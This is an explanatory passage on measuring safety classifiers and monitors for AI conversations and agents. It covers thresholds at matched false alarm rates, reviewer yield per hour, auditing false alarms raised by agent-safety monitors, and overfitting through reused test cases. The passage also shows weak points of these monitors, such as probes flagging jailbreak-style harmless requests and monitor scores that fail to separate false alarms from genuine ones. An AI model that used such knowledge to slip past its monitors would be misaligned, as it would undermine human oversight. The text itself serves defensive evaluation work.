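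Comparing classifiers at matched false alarm rates has weaknesses. The threshold for each model depends on about 24 flagged requests out of 536 harmless ones, so the true false alarm rate could be from about 3% to 7%. The choice of harmless requests matters even more. When the researchers set the threshold only on harmless requests with alarming words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination", one simple probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 4% for refusal. Tests of a severity classifier should include the kinds of harmless conversation it will receive in use, in realistic proportions.

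### Severe cases found per reviewer hour

People who run a review queue may care most about how many severe conversations reviewers find per hour. If each conversation takes six minutes to read, reviewers find 0.85 an hour with classifier 3 and 0.75 with classifier 4. For the first five places in the queue alone, the rates are four an hour with classifier 3 and nine with classifier 4.

Conversations don't all take six minutes, however, and a classifier that favours long ones produces less per hour at the same recall. Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020), in *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment*, built reading time into their measure. They ranked 242 Reddit users, 42 of whom experts had judged to be at severe risk of suicide, for a clinician who reads down the list:

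expected people found = Σ *g<sub>k</sub>* × 2<sup>−*T*(*k*)/*h*</sup>

*T*(*k*) is the time it takes to reach person *k*, and *h* is the time by which half of the clinicians have stopped. The gain *g<sub>k</sub>* is 0.49 for a person at severe risk and zero for anyone else. The 0.49 is the assumed chance that the clinician opens the person's posts (64%) and then flags the person (77%). With *h* at three hours, clinicians read for an average of about 4 hours and 20 minutes.

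The researchers' model scored 12.49, compared with 11.70 for a standard baseline and 20.39 for the best possible order. The gain over the baseline is a little less than one more person found, which is much easier to judge than a difference in NDCG. Two of the simpler systems also ranked in the opposite order under NDCG. Shing and colleagues set the reading speeds and probabilities before testing, but took them from studies of people searching for documents, not of clinicians, so the absolute numbers are rough.

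The order in which clinicians read each person's posts mattered more than the choice of ranking model. With the same ranking of people, clinicians would find an expected 9.98 people if they read the oldest posts first and 12.17 if they read the newest first. Showing reviewers the worst passage of a conversation first may help a team more than replacing its classifier.

Evaluators also have to state what a yield figure counts. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, ranked 510 alarms about AI agents, 239 of them false, so that reviewers could clear the false ones first. They kept the labels sealed until every ranking was final. With time to review 5% of the alarms, or 27, reviewers would find 22.67 false alarms on average with the new method, 18 with a language model that judged each case again, and 12 with the monitor's own scores.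 They would find about 13 by reviewing alarms in random order, so the monitor's scores did not help separate false alarms from genuine ones.

Those results are useful for reducing a backlog of alarms. But if 22.67 of the 27 alarms are false, reviewers see only about four genuine ones, when most alarms in a severity queue should be genuine.

### How a good score can mislead

If an evaluator tries several values of *k* or *p* and reports the best, some of the improvement is luck. Gao tried a new training objective on one dataset after seeing the test results, and detection at the 10% false alarm setting rose from 78% to 81%. A version for the 5% setting, which Gao had chosen in advance, reduced detection from 72% to 57%. To guard against selective reporting, a colleague can compare the report with a dated copy of the plan and recompute the scorecard for every value the team considered.

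Reusing the same few severe cases has a similar effect, even if the parameters never change. A classifier with a true recall of 80% has about a 4% chance of catching at least 28 of 30 severe cases. If a team tests ten equally good versions on those 30 cases, the chance that at least one version catches 28 or more is 36%, assuming their errors are independent. MIT's pilot reused cases in this way for a different rating, the level of risk under the EU AI Act. The researchers tried six revised prompts on the same ten incidents that had revealed the problem, then reported that the best combination matched the human baseline. A team should log how many versions it has tested and keep a sealed set of severe cases for one final test.

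Test labels from a model related to the classifier can hide the errors that matter most. If both models miss the same three of ten severe conversations, measured recall is seven out of seven. Simple labelling rules can also distort results. In the study of latent monitors, Mishra and colleagues counted any reply to a harmful request as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. An audit of 135 replies counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Mislabelled refusals and partial answers accounted for much of the apparent advantage of reading the monitor just before the reply. Evaluators can check for both problems by having people label a random sample from every score band without seeing any model's grade, then recomputing recall from those labels alone.

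The kinds of harm can also change after labelling. Gao set a threshold for 10% false alarms on one set of cases, but in the test the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (19%). If both sets had come from the same source, a result that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%. A team can look for such changes by labelling a small new sample from all score bands each month and comparing the false alarms and misses with those in the original test. When a new kind of harm appears, the team should test recall on it separately, with at least 14 independent examples if it wants to show a recall of 80%.
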